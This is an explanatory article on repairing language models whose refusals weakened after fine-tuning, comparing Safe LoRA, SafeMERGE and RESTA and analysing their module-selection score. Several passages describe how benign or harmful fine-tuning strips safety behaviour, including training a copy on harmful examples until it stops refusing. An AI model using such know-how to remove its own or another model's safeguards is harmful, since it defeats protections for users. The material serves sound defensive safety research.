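# Layer-selective merging of safety-aligned and fine-tuned weights

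## Why merge only some layers of a fine-tuned model?

Layer-selective merging is a way to repair language models that have lost part of their safety training. Typically, a company or researcher takes a chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests, trains it further on their own task, and finds that it now answers requests it used to refuse. The repair blends the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of a safer model, but only in the layers where the further training seems to have done harm.

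Merging involves several closely related models. The base model has only been pretrained to predict text. The aligned model is the chat or instruct version the developer made from it. The fine-tuned model is the aligned model after training on the user's task. Some methods also use a safe model, the aligned model after extra training on harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

### Layers, modules and LoRA

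Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers with the same design. Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) into each token, and an MLP part, a small feed-forward network that then transforms the result for each token separately.

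Attention and the MLP both consist of weight matrices, or modules. In Llama-2, attention has four. The query and key projections (q_proj and k_proj) determine how much weight one token gives to another, the value projection (v_proj) determines what information passes between them, and the output projection (o_proj) feeds the result back into the main stream of computation. The MLP has three more (gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj), which makes seven modules per layer and 224 across all 32 layers.

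Full fine-tuning changes all of them, which takes a lot of memory. The cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix W and trains a small correction beside it:

W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A is d by r and B is r by k, with r much smaller than both d and k. (Hu and colleagues write the product as BA, but the merging literature often swaps the letters. Implementations also multiply the product by a fixed scaling factor, which the formula above omits.) A query projection in Llama-2-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, so it has nearly 17 million parameters, while A and B at r = 8 have about 65,500 in total. One of the two matrices starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the aligned model.

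LoRA can adapt any module, but people often apply it only to q_proj and v_proj. Hu and colleagues compared the options on GPT-3, using the same number of trainable parameters for each. Adapting the query and value projections together at rank 4 scored 73.7% on a test of turning questions into SQL, against 70.4% for the query projection alone at rank 8. They froze the MLP modules for simplicity and parameter efficiency, and left adapting them to later work. The habit of adapting q_proj and v_proj therefore comes from what is efficient and good enough for learning a task, not from where safety training sits in a model.

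Papers on merging tend to call each LoRA update a "layer", which can mislead readers because a model with two adapted modules in each of its 32 blocks has 64 such updates. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports merging 28 LoRA layers of Llama-2. This means 28 of 64 modules, or 44%, but readers could take it to mean 28 of the 32 blocks, which is nearly the whole network. The merged modules could lie in as few as 14 blocks or as many as 28. Qwen-2-7B has 28 blocks, so at most 56 modules can be merged.

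### How harmless training erodes refusals

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, for six passes through the data, using rank-8 LoRA on q_proj and v_proj. Accuracy on the maths rose from 22.7% to 27.4%, but so did the harmfulness rate, which is the percentage of replies to harmful prompts that a second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified as unsafe. That rate rose from 5.0% to 27.8% on the DirectHarm benchmark and from 2.0% to 16.4% on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful prompts. The training data contained no requests for help with a crime and nothing that rewarded giving such help.

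DirectHarm is deliberately sensitive to safety loss. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, compiled its 400 blunt requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models often fail, so a broader sample of harmful requests would probably show less damage. But it is well established that benign fine-tuning can weaken safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported early on that common, benign datasets weaken refusals, though less than harmful data does, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) documents substantial safety loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B after LoRA training on GSM8K. Not every combination of model and task suffers. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave slightly fewer harmful replies on HEx-PHI after training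 on code (8.0%, down from 9.1%).

The measured loss of safety also depends on the prompt. Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama-2 chat model on the same maths problems and, with a plain chat format, saw the rate of harmful replies on DirectHarm rise from 2.75% to 11.00%. (Their judge, GPT-4, counted only replies with the worst score on a five-point scale, which may explain part of the gap from the figures above.) The same fine-tuned weights produced harmful replies only 1.08% of the time when Meta's recommended safety prompt, which was not used in training, was added before each test question. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, the rate was 18.08%. A harmfulness rate therefore depends on the weights, the prompt format and the judge together, and at least some of the safety behaviour that seems lost must still be in the network, where a suitable prompt can restore it.

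Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens safety alignment. According to the survey in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), some think alignment is shallow, meaning that it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply or occupies only a sparse set of weights, so a little training can undo it. Others blame the fine-tuning data, for instance its similarity to the examples used for alignment. A popular version of this second view is that a few training examples push the weights directly against safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by fine-tuning on the examples that conflicted most with safety, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection. All three broke refusals to a comparable degree, so cleaning the dataset is unlikely to be enough, which is one reason to look for a way to repair the weights after fine-tuning.

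### Averaging two models

The simplest such repair is to average. Linear merging takes each weight of the fine-tuned model and the weight at the same position in the aligned model, and computes

θ_merged = α θ_fine-tuned + (1 − α) θ_aligned

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, and the mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. The merged model is identical to the fine-tuned model at α = 1 and keeps none of the fine-tuning at α = 0.

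Merging can work when two models were trained from the same starting weights, because each has moved only some way from them and corresponding weights still have roughly the same function. It generally fails for networks trained separately from random starting points, where a given position in one has no particular relation to the same position in the other. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) reviews a line of experiments in which the average of two networks kept high accuracy when the two shared part of their training path. This is an empirical regularity, and no theorem guarantees it for a given pair. Where it holds, the merge needs no training examples or gradients, just one pass of arithmetic over the stored weights.

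A LoRA fine-tune and the aligned model it started from share the same frozen matrix W, so a weighted average of W + ΔW and W is W + αΔW, where α is the weight on the fine-tuned model. Merging the two therefore scales down every update by the same factor. If the other model is instead a safe model with its own update, ΔW_safe, the result is W + αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, which scales down the task update and adds part of the safety update.

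Farn and colleagues tested the first of these, merging with the aligned model, on three model families and four tasks. They tried nine values of α and kept the one that did best on held-out task data, without considering safety. Merging helped most with Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. Fine-tuning had raised its harmfulness rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, from zero to 30.06%. Merging lowered the rate to 0.32%, while the task score barely changed, from 0.571 to 0.574. Merging helped less in other cases, such as Qwen2.5 on the same medical task, where the rate on HEx-PHI fell only from 12.4% to 11.1%.

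RESTA, the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, targets the harm more directly. They first made an unsafe copy of the aligned model by training it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. Subtracting the copy's weights from those of the aligned model gives a safety vector. RESTA adds a multiple of this vector to the fine-tuned model, which amounts to subtracting a harmful update. The method assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights by a useful task part minus λ times the safety vector, so adding γ times the vector leaves a deficit of only λ − γ. Nobody knows λ in advance, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

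For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned with LoRA, average harmfulness fell from 18.6% to 5.1% across five fine-tuning datasets and three existing safety benchmarks. The 5.1% figure includes a second step, which deletes a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes and scales up the rest. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that task performance fell by about 2.4% on average.

### The case for selectivity

Both repairs use a single strength for the whole network. Farn and colleagues scale every module's update by α, and RESTA adds the safety vector to every module, scaled by γ. If fine-tuning did most of its harm in a few modules, a merge strong enough to repair them also unnecessarily weakens the others, where the update may hold only harmless skills such as arithmetic.

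Djuhera and colleagues report losses of this kind. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, raised its accuracy from 55.2% to 72.6%. Accuracy fell to 57.1% after RESTA, which erased nearly all of the gain, and to 64.5% after a merge with the aligned model. These figures are hard to reconcile with the medical result of Farn and colleagues, where merging did not reduce performance. One difference is that Farn and colleagues chose α to protect performance on the task. Another is that Djuhera and colleagues write the operation as the fine-tuned weights plus half of the aligned weights, which is a sum and not an average, so it is unclear whether they tested the same method. Dilution therefore looks like a real risk of merging the whole model, but not an inevitable one, and its size depends on how carefully someone sets the mixing weight.

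Selective merging is meant to avoid the risk altogether. The two main methods, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, score each module using its weights and modify only those with low scores. The other modules keep their full fine-tuning updates.

Selective merging can beat a well-tuned full merge only if a minority of modules accounts for most of the safety damage and those modules matter less to the task than to safety. If the updates that broke refusals also taught the model maths, singling them out gives no advantage.

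The evidence that fine-tuning damages safety only in certain layers is mixed. Guo and colleagues measured how sharply the probability of a refusal reacts to small changes in each module's weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in the down_proj module of the last layer, while the middle layers had become less sensitive. For ordinary science questions, the rise in that last module was only 1.2-fold. This looks like local damage, but it gives limited support to a method that repairs q_proj and v_proj, because the affected modules belong to the MLP, which LoRA in its usual placement never changes. Sensitivity also depends on the whole network's computation, so a module can become more sensitive even if its own weights haven't changed.

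A test in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) suggests the opposite. It starts with a model that merging had made safer, returns selected layers to their earlier weights, and measures safety again on three benchmarks. Most of the layers contributed something. The test concerns where merging adds safety, which may not be where fine-tuning removes it, but it is a reason not to assume that a few layers account for all of the safety.

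Selective merging also requires the damage to be detectable from the weights alone. This is a large part of its appeal, since inspecting weights requires no harmful prompts, judge model or test runs. But the condition is demanding, because a model's harmfulness can depend on the prompt, which a score computed from weights does not take into account. Lyu and colleagues found that the same weights were about ten times as harmful under one prompt as under another.

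So to evaluate any such method, we need to know whether it selects the modules where fine-tuning did the damage, or whether merging some other set of the same size would have worked as well. We also need to know whether its selection agrees with what experiments unrelated to merging have found about where a model's safe behaviour lies.

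## How do Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE choose and repair modules?

Both methods start from a finished LoRA fine-tune. They compare each module's update with the change that alignment training made to the same module, and repair the updates that match it poorly. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test. SafeMERGE, which Djuhera and colleagues first posted in March 2025, uses the same test but a different repair. The revised SafeMERGE paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026.

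### Scoring a module

The test requires the weights of the base model and the aligned model, plus the LoRA factors A and B from the fine-tune. For each module with a LoRA update:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get the alignment difference, V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm).
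3. Multiply the LoRA update by this matrix to get CΔW, where ΔW = AB.
4. Compute the similarity score, ρ = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖). The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results.
5. If ρ is below the threshold τ, repair the module. Otherwise leave its update alone.

The score is the cosine of the angle between ΔW and CΔW, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if C changes only the length of the update, and falls the more C changes the update's direction. The fixed scaling factor that LoRA software applies to AB cancels out.

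Safe LoRA repairs a flagged module by replacing ΔW with CΔW. Since CΔW = (CA)B, an implementer only has to overwrite A with CA. The adapter keeps its shape and rank, so inference needs no changes. Hsu and colleagues also describe a version that repairs a fixed number of the lowest-scoring modules instead of using a threshold. For full fine-tuning, they apply C to the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the starting weights.

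Most developers of open-weight models release both a base and a chat version, so V is easy to obtain. If only the chat version is available, a user could fine-tune a copy on harmful examples until it stops refusing, and subtract that copy's weights instead of the base model's. Hsu and colleagues tried both versions of V on a Llama-2 model trained only on harmful data, and the repaired models had nearly the same harmfulness scores.

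SafeMERGE chooses modules with the same five steps. Its formula uses only weight updates, although the paper's introduction mentions layer activations, the values that a layer computes while the model processes a prompt. A module's score therefore doesn't depend on how much its update matters for harmful requests.

### From a projection to a shortcut

Hsu and colleagues assume that subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights isolates something related to safety. They hypothesise that fine-tuning damages safety when its updates point away from this difference. The natural remedy would be to keep only the part of an update that lies in the space V defines, and the matrix that does this is the standard projection

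Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The projection Ĉ maps each column of the update to the nearest combination of V's columns. LoRA updates are already low-rank, so the projected update is low-rank and inside the space associated with alignment. Hsu and colleagues argue that this preserves both usefulness and safety. However, the projection may remove the part of the update needed for the task, so their argument doesn't show that the repaired update still performs it. Also, if V is square and has full rank, its columns span the whole space, so Ĉ is the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged.

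In practice, Safe LoRA uses C, which avoids the inverse. On an Nvidia H100, computing C took 0.0086 seconds and computing Ĉ took 2.17 seconds, about 250 times as long. If these times are for one module, as the description suggests, then 64 modules take about half a second with C and about 2.3 minutes with Ĉ. Speed alone is a weak reason to prefer C, because both matrices depend only on the base and aligned models, so a user can compute either one once and reuse it for every fine-tune.

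The shortcut, C, also did somewhat better than Ĉ in a small comparison. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, and had GPT-4 rate the replies to harmful prompts from 1 (safest) to 5. The average rating was 1.055 after repair with C and 1.18 after repair with Ĉ. On MT-Bench, which scores general chat quality out of ten, the model got 6.34 with C and 5.96 with Ĉ. After training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the two repairs gave almost the same results.

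### How much of the update survives in Safe LoRA

C is not strictly a projection, because it multiplies each of its own directions by a different factor instead of keeping some at full strength and removing the others. These factors (the eigenvalues of C) add up to ‖V‖, and for a square module their average is the root-mean-square size of the entries of V. Weights in such attention matrices are typically a few hundredths, and alignment training usually changes them by less than that, so C shrinks most directions to a few percent of their original size or less. An update keeps a meaningful size only if much of it lies along the few directions in which alignment training changed the module most.

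For many flagged modules, then, Safe LoRA probably comes close to deleting the update. In the PureBad experiment, Hsu and colleagues repaired all 64 modules, and the results are what we would expect if the repair had erased nearly all of the fine-tuning. The repaired model scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 on MT-Bench, against 1.058 and 6.31 for the original chat model, and both models failed to refuse 3.03% of the harmful prompts. Erasing the update is a good outcome when the training data is purely malicious, but the experiment doesn't show that the repair can separate harm from useful learning within a module.

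Safe LoRA therefore depends heavily on which modules it selects. If a flagged module loses most of its update, task performance has to come mainly from the unflagged modules.

### Mixing in a safe model

In a flagged module, SafeMERGE takes the weighted average of the task update, ΔW_f, and the safe model's update, ΔW_s:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s

At α = 0.8, the module keeps 80% of its task update and gains 20% of the safety update.

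This gives SafeMERGE a source of safety that Safe LoRA lacks. Safe LoRA can only filter what fine-tuning added, so its result can be at most about as safe as the aligned model. Some aligned models are not very safe. Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, for example, gave harmful replies to 18.2% of DirectHarm prompts before any task fine-tuning. Merging with a safer model can in principle bring the rate below that.

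Djuhera and colleagues make the safe model by fine-tuning the aligned model on a public collection of harmful prompts paired with safe answers. They use the same LoRA settings as for the task and train for ten passes through the data. For each model, they try 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and keep the safest version.

More examples did not always help. Qwen-2's harmfulness rate on DirectHarm was 15.5% with 100 examples, 6.8% with 500, 7.5% with 1,000 and 9.2% with 2,500. Llama-2 did best with 1,000 examples, at 1.3%, compared with 5.0% for the original chat model. A few hundred to a thousand examples therefore seem to be enough, though Djuhera and colleagues chose the best version using DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, the same benchmarks they later used to evaluate the merged models.

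The safe model is trained without task data, so one safe model can be reused for every fine-tune of the same aligned model. A fine-tuning provider with many customers would need to train it only once.

Djuhera and colleagues also tried replacing the weighted average with two other rules. DARE, the random deletion and rescaling that RESTA also uses, gave nearly the same results as the weighted average. TIES, which drops small entries and resolves sign conflicts between the updates, was unreliable. With TIES, Llama-2's accuracy on PubMedQA returned to 55.2%, its score before fine-tuning. The weighted average is therefore the sensible default.

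### Averaging products or averaging factors

The merging formula averages the products, A_fB_f and A_sB_s. LoRA software stores the factors separately and can also average the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately. The "linear" option in PEFT, a widely used library for LoRA and similar methods, does this, according to Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods*. Djuhera and colleagues name PEFT as the software for their RESTA comparison, but not for SafeMERGE itself. They may have used it for both, since PEFT offers all three rules they tested.

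The two calculations give different models. Averaging the factors and then multiplying them gives

(αA_f + (1 − α)A_s)(αB_f + (1 − α)B_s) = α²A_fB_f + (1 − α)²A_sB_s + α(1 − α)(A_fB_s + A_sB_f)

At α = 0.8, the task update gets a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.8, and the safety update only 0.04 instead of 0.2. Each of the two cross terms, A_fB_s and A_sB_f, gets 0.16, four times the weight of the safety update. Weighting the factors by the square roots of α and 1 − α restores the intended 0.8 and 0.2, but raises each cross term's weight to 0.4.

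Each cross term multiplies matrices from two separately trained updates. In each update, B picks out features of the module's input and A determines what the update adds to the module's output. The term A_fB_s responds to features that safety training picked out, but produces outputs learned for the task. Neither training run included this combination, so there is no reason to expect it to help. *LoRA Merging with SVD* reports that such terms interfere and reduce performance, and that merging the products AB works better.

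An implementer can avoid the problem by adding the averaged product to the full weight matrix. To keep a separate adapter, they can place αA_f and (1 − α)A_s side by side and stack B_f on top of B_s. Multiplying the resulting matrices gives exactly the intended average but doubles the rank from 8 to 16. Hugging Face calls this concatenation and recommends trying it first. If SafeMERGE's published results came from averaged factors, its best value of α may not be best for an implementation that averages products.

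### Thresholds and module counts

The main experiments on both methods apply LoRA only to q_proj and v_proj, which gives 64 candidate modules in the Llama models and 56 in the Qwen models. The number of modules each method changed varies widely.

| Method and model | Fine-tuning data | τ | Modules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, Llama-2 | Dialogue summaries, about 10% harmful examples | 0.35 | 7 of 64 (11%) |
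| Safe LoRA, Llama-2 | The same task, 30% harmful | – | 18 of 64 (28%) |
| Safe LoRA, Llama-2 | The same task, 50% harmful | – | 34 of 64 (53%) |
| Safe LoRA, Llama-3 | Dialogue summaries, about 10% harmful | – | about 35% |
| SafeMERGE, Llama-2 | Maths (GSM8K) | 0.7 | 28 of 64 (44%) |
| SafeMERGE, Llama-3.1 | Maths (GSM8K) | about 0.7 | 29 of 64 (45%) |
| SafeMERGE, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 | Maths (GSM8K) | about 0.7 | 34 of 56 (61%) |

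Only the first row fits the idea that a few modules are damaged and the rest are intact. In Hsu and colleagues' summarisation test, a few modules scored clearly lower than the rest, and a threshold of 0.35 selected them. SafeMERGE usually repairs close to half of the adapted modules, and in Qwen it repairs most of them. The thresholds, data and training settings all differ, so the counts don't show that one method is inherently more selective.

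In SafeMERGE, raising the threshold τ repairs more modules, and lowering the mixing weight α repairs each one more strongly, so the two settings partly compensate for each other. At τ = 0 the method merges nothing, and at τ = 1 it is a full merge with the safe model. Djuhera and colleagues found the best balance at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.75, with α at 0.8 for the two Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen-2 on the maths task. They report good results for α from 0.6 to 0.9. Merging only eight modules reduced harmfulness substantially, so it is unclear how many of the other twenty or more were needed.

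Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE used the same thresholds in further tests on telecommunications questions. Both methods should then flag the same modules, so comparing them tests the repair step rather than the selection.

### Tuning and cost

Hsu and colleagues describe Safe LoRA as requiring no data or training, which is true of the calculation but not of choosing the threshold τ. They balanced harmfulness against task performance by measuring both at different thresholds, which requires harmful prompts and a judge. They also repaired more modules when the training data contained a higher proportion of harmful examples, which someone who receives only the finished weights may not know.

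The weights may help indicate how much repair a model needs. For each module, Hsu and colleagues computed 1/(1 + the distance between ΔW and CΔW), then combined the results into one figure for the model. For Llama-2, this figure was 0.80 after training on Alpaca, 0.73 after training on the summaries with harmful examples mixed in, and 0.45 after training on PureBad. They cite the low PureBad figure as their reason for repairing every module in that model. But three datasets are too few to establish a rule for setting the threshold from this measure.

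Djuhera and colleagues tuned SafeMERGE's two settings on the same benchmarks they used to report results. They defend this as standard practice, since DirectHarm and HEx-PHI have no separate validation sets. As a check, they tuned the settings for Llama-3.1 on 20% of the data and tested on the remaining 80%. The best threshold was again about 0.7, and the results were consistent with the main ones. This makes overfitting less of a concern for that model and task, but the check didn't cover other kinds of harmful prompts.

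Both methods need little computation. Djuhera and colleagues say that SafeMERGE's computation is proportional to the number of LoRA parameters, which they put at 0.5–1% of the model, but rank-8 LoRA on 64 modules of Llama-2-7B has only about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06%. Their estimate also leaves out constructing C, which requires multiplying full-size matrices, but this appears to take under a second on a modern GPU, based on Hsu and colleagues' timings. Memory is not a serious obstacle either, since Safe LoRA can keep the alignment matrices on disk and load them one at a time.

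Training SafeMERGE's safe model adds the most computation. It takes about 310 steps with 1,000 examples, ten passes and a batch size of 32.

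## What does the similarity score measure?

The similarity score compares an update ΔW with CΔW, a distorted copy of the same update, which gives the score some surprising properties. Two papers describe it in ways that suggest a comparison with the alignment difference V instead. Hsu and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that an update has moved away from V, and Djuhera and colleagues write that SafeMERGE merges modules only when their updates are "sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction". Neither paper contains the derivations below, but they follow from the published formula by linear algebra.

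### The formula in terms of singular values

We can split any matrix into parts that each map one input direction to one output direction, scaled by a number called the singular value. We write σᵢ for the singular values of V and uᵢ for the matching output directions (its left singular vectors). A large σᵢ means alignment training strongly changed what the module outputs in direction uᵢ. The uᵢ are at right angles to one another, and if we include those where σᵢ is zero, any output of the module is a combination of them.

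Any update ΔW divides along the same directions. Let sᵢ be the share of its energy (the sum of its squared entries) that lies along uᵢ, so the shares add up to 1. Multiplying by C rescales the part along uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖, so the two quantities in the cosine are

⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ = ‖VᵀΔW‖² / ‖V‖ = ‖ΔW‖² Σσᵢ²sᵢ / ‖V‖

‖CΔW‖ = ‖ΔW‖ √(Σσᵢ⁴sᵢ) / ‖V‖

Dividing the first by ‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖ cancels the sizes of both matrices and leaves

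ρ = Σσᵢ²sᵢ / √(Σσᵢ⁴sᵢ)

The numerator is the average of σᵢ² over the update's directions, weighted by how much of the update lies in each. The denominator is the root mean square of the same values. The two are equal when the values are all the same, and the denominator becomes larger relative to the numerator as the values become more unequal. The score therefore measures how evenly alignment training changed the directions that the update uses, regardless of how large those changes were.

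### A two-by-two example

Suppose a module has two inputs and two outputs, and V = diag(3, 1), so alignment training changed the first output direction three times as strongly as the second. The table gives the similarity scores of several updates. Where it lists only one column of an update, the other column is all zeros.

| Update ΔW | Share in the strong direction | Share in the weak direction | Score ρ | Size after multiplying by C |
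|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column (1, 0) | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2.85 times the original |
| Column (0, 1) | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.32 times |
| Column (1, 3) | 10% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.95 times |
| Identity matrix | 50% | 50% | 0.78 | 2.02 times |
| V or −V | 90% | 10% | 0.96 | 2.70 times |

For the column (1, 3), the numerator is 9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the denominator is √(81 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 3, so the score is 0.6. No update can score lower with this V. In general, the minimum is 2ab/(a² + b²), where a and b are the largest and smallest singular values of V.

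An update entirely in the strong direction or entirely in the weak direction scores 1. As an update turns from the strong direction to the weak one, its score falls to 0.6 and then rises back to 1. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore flag (1, 3) but not (0, 1), even though (0, 1) is further from what alignment training mainly changed.

The result is different if V has output directions with a singular value of exactly zero, meaning that alignment training left them completely unchanged. An update that lies entirely in those directions gives CΔW = 0, so the cosine is 0/0, which is undefined. Many software routines avoid dividing by zero by keeping the denominator above a tiny positive number, which yields a score of 0 and flags the module. An update with 99% of its energy in those directions and 1% in a single direction that alignment training did change scores √0.01, or 0.1. Djuhera and colleagues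 are therefore right that the test can catch orthogonal updates, but only where V has such unchanged directions, and a square V of full rank has none.

### Strengthening and undoing alignment score the same

The numerator of the cosine contains ‖VᵀΔW‖², which is a square, so ρ is never negative. Replacing ΔW with −ΔW changes nothing.

The update ΔW = −V removes all of a module's alignment training, because W_aligned − V = W_base. The update ΔW = +V instead moves the module the same distance further in the direction of alignment training. Both updates score 0.96 in the two-by-two example, well above the thresholds in use. In a real module the score depends on the singular values, but it is always the same for V and −V. Djuhera and colleagues' description is wrong about "opposed" updates, because the test cannot distinguish them from updates that reinforce alignment.

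A direct cosine between ΔW and V would distinguish V from −V, since it equals 1 when ΔW = V and −1 when ΔW = −V. However, most updates would probably score close to zero, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. A query projection in Llama-2-7B has nearly 17 million entries, and the cosine between two unrelated matrices of that size is typically a few ten-thousandths.

The score also doesn't depend on which inputs activate the update. The shares sᵢ describe only the output directions, so rotating the inputs that ΔW responds to leaves every share the same. One update might respond to features of harmful requests and another only to arithmetic problems, but they would get the same score if their energy were spread the same way over the output directions. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) corrects LoRA updates differently, using both the input and output directions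 of V, so an update counts as fully aligned only if it matches V on both sides.

### What a random update scores

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary update would get. Suppose an update has the same share of its energy in each of a module's d output directions, so that sᵢ = 1/d. The formula then becomes

ρ = Σσᵢ² / √(d Σσᵢ⁴) = √(r/d), where r = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

The number r is the effective rank of V. It equals d if alignment training changed every direction equally and approaches 1 if nearly all of the change was in a single direction. A LoRA update with random entries isn't spread perfectly evenly across directions, but its score will usually be close to this value unless a few directions dominate V.

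This baseline does not depend on the fine-tuning data. In a module with 4,096 output directions, a random update scores below a threshold of 0.7 whenever the effective rank of V is less than about 2,000, and below a threshold of 0.35 whenever it is less than about 500. A module can therefore get a low score because alignment training concentrated its changes in relatively few directions, whatever the later fine-tuning did.

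If V is a large square matrix of independent random numbers, its effective rank is about half its dimension, so the baseline score for a random update is √0.5, or about 0.71. This is close to the threshold of 0.7 that Djuhera and colleagues found best for Llama-2. The match may be a coincidence, since real alignment differences are not pure noise and probably have a lower effective rank. Still, a score of about 0.7 is no evidence that an update is close to V, because two unrelated random matrices would produce it.

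The score also depends on the module's shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query and value projections both have 4,096 inputs, but the query projection has 4,096 outputs and the value projection only 1,024. With random numbers in both V and the update, the query projection would score 0.71 and the value projection 0.89. The best threshold that Djuhera and colleagues found for this model, 0.75, lies between these scores. It would be worth checking whether the 29 modules SafeMERGE flagged there were mainly query projections.

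Differences in the baseline could also explain why a threshold that suits one model fails on another. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 19,000 ordinary instruction-following examples mixed with 1,000 unsafe ones, then applied Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5, the default in its released code. On Gemma-3-4B-it, the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse, fell from 48.85% to 4.04%. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it rose from 60.58% to 62.12%. They also tried the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues had used, but it selected so few modules that Safe LoRA made almost no difference.

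One possible reason is that alignment training left differently shaped changes in the two models, so a threshold of 0.5 flagged the damaged modules in one and missed them in the other. The repair itself may also have worked less well on Llama. Comparing the number of modules flagged in each model would be a first step in distinguishing these explanations.

Anyone with V could easily correct for the baseline by scoring a few random updates of the same rank for each module and comparing the fine-tuned update's score with theirs. If the score flags nearly the same modules for the random updates, the selection mostly reflects the shape of V. This test requires no harmful prompts or judge model.

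### The exact projection should flag nothing

If V is square and has full rank, the exact projection Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which C replaces for speed, is the identity matrix. Every update then equals its own projection and scores 1, so no threshold below 1 flags any module.

We should expect V to have full rank in Llama-2-7B, where the query and value projections are both square. Alignment training that updates all the weights is unlikely to leave any combination of the 4,096 output directions exactly unchanged. Even if it nearly did, rounding the stored weights would almost always introduce a small change. The formula fails differently for Llama-3-8B's value projections, where V has fewer rows than columns, so VᵀV has no inverse. Using the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute, again makes Ĉ the identity if V's rows are independent.

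Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact projection works. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the purely harmful PureBad data, its average harmfulness was 4.66 on the five-point scale. If Ĉ were the identity, repairing the model with it would leave that score unchanged, but they report that it fell to 1.18. The Alpaca results are just as puzzling. Fine-tuning on Alpaca gave a harmfulness score of 2.25 and a chat quality score of 5.06 out of ten. After repair with Ĉ, the scores were 1.06 and 6.3, almost the same as the original chat model's.

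So the matrix Hsu and colleagues used cannot have been the identity. Numerical error could explain this. In a random square matrix of this size, the largest singular value is typically thousands of times the smallest. Forming VᵀV squares that ratio to tens of millions, which exceeds the roughly seven digits of precision in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The computed inverse would be unreliable, especially in the weakest directions. Their software may instead have discarded small singular values, which would turn Ĉ into a real projection onto the stronger directions. They don't say how they calculated the inverse, so the 1.18 remains unexplained.

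Marchenko Breneur and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only the strongest directions of V, enough to account for 95% of its energy. If P projects onto some of the directions, the cosine between ΔW and PΔW is the square root of the share of the update's energy in those directions. This is much closer to what Hsu and colleagues say their score measures. If we keep only the strong direction in the two-by-two example, the column (1, 0) still scores 1, but (1, 3) scores 0.32 and an update close to (0, 1) scores close to 0. The sign of the update would still not affect the score, and neither would the inputs unless we also project on the input side.

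### Is the repair just shrinkage?

Safe LoRA also uses C to repair the modules it flags, and the last column of the table shows that C changes the size of an update as well as its direction. The general formula is

‖CΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖ = √(Σσᵢ⁴sᵢ) / ‖V‖

If we multiply V by 0.01, every score in the table stays the same, but every repaired update becomes 100 times smaller. The column (1, 0) would keep 2.8% of its size and (0, 1) would keep 0.3%. A true projection would stay the same, because the directions of V don't depend on its size. With C, the strength of the repair depends partly on how far alignment training moved the weights.

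For an update spread evenly over the outputs of a square module, the surviving fraction is the root-mean-square entry of V divided by the module's random score. If the entries of V were typically 0.002 and the random score were 0.5, the update would keep 0.4% of its size, and the repaired module would be almost identical to the aligned one. An update concentrated in V's strongest directions could keep much more.

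Safe LoRA may therefore repair a model largely by shrinking its weights back towards the aligned weights, and the direction of the remaining change may matter little. The close match between the repaired and original Llama-2 models after PureBad fits this explanation. The match was about as close when Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. In that test, the repair lowered harmfulness from 4.71 to 1.05, and the repaired model scored 6.40 for chat quality.

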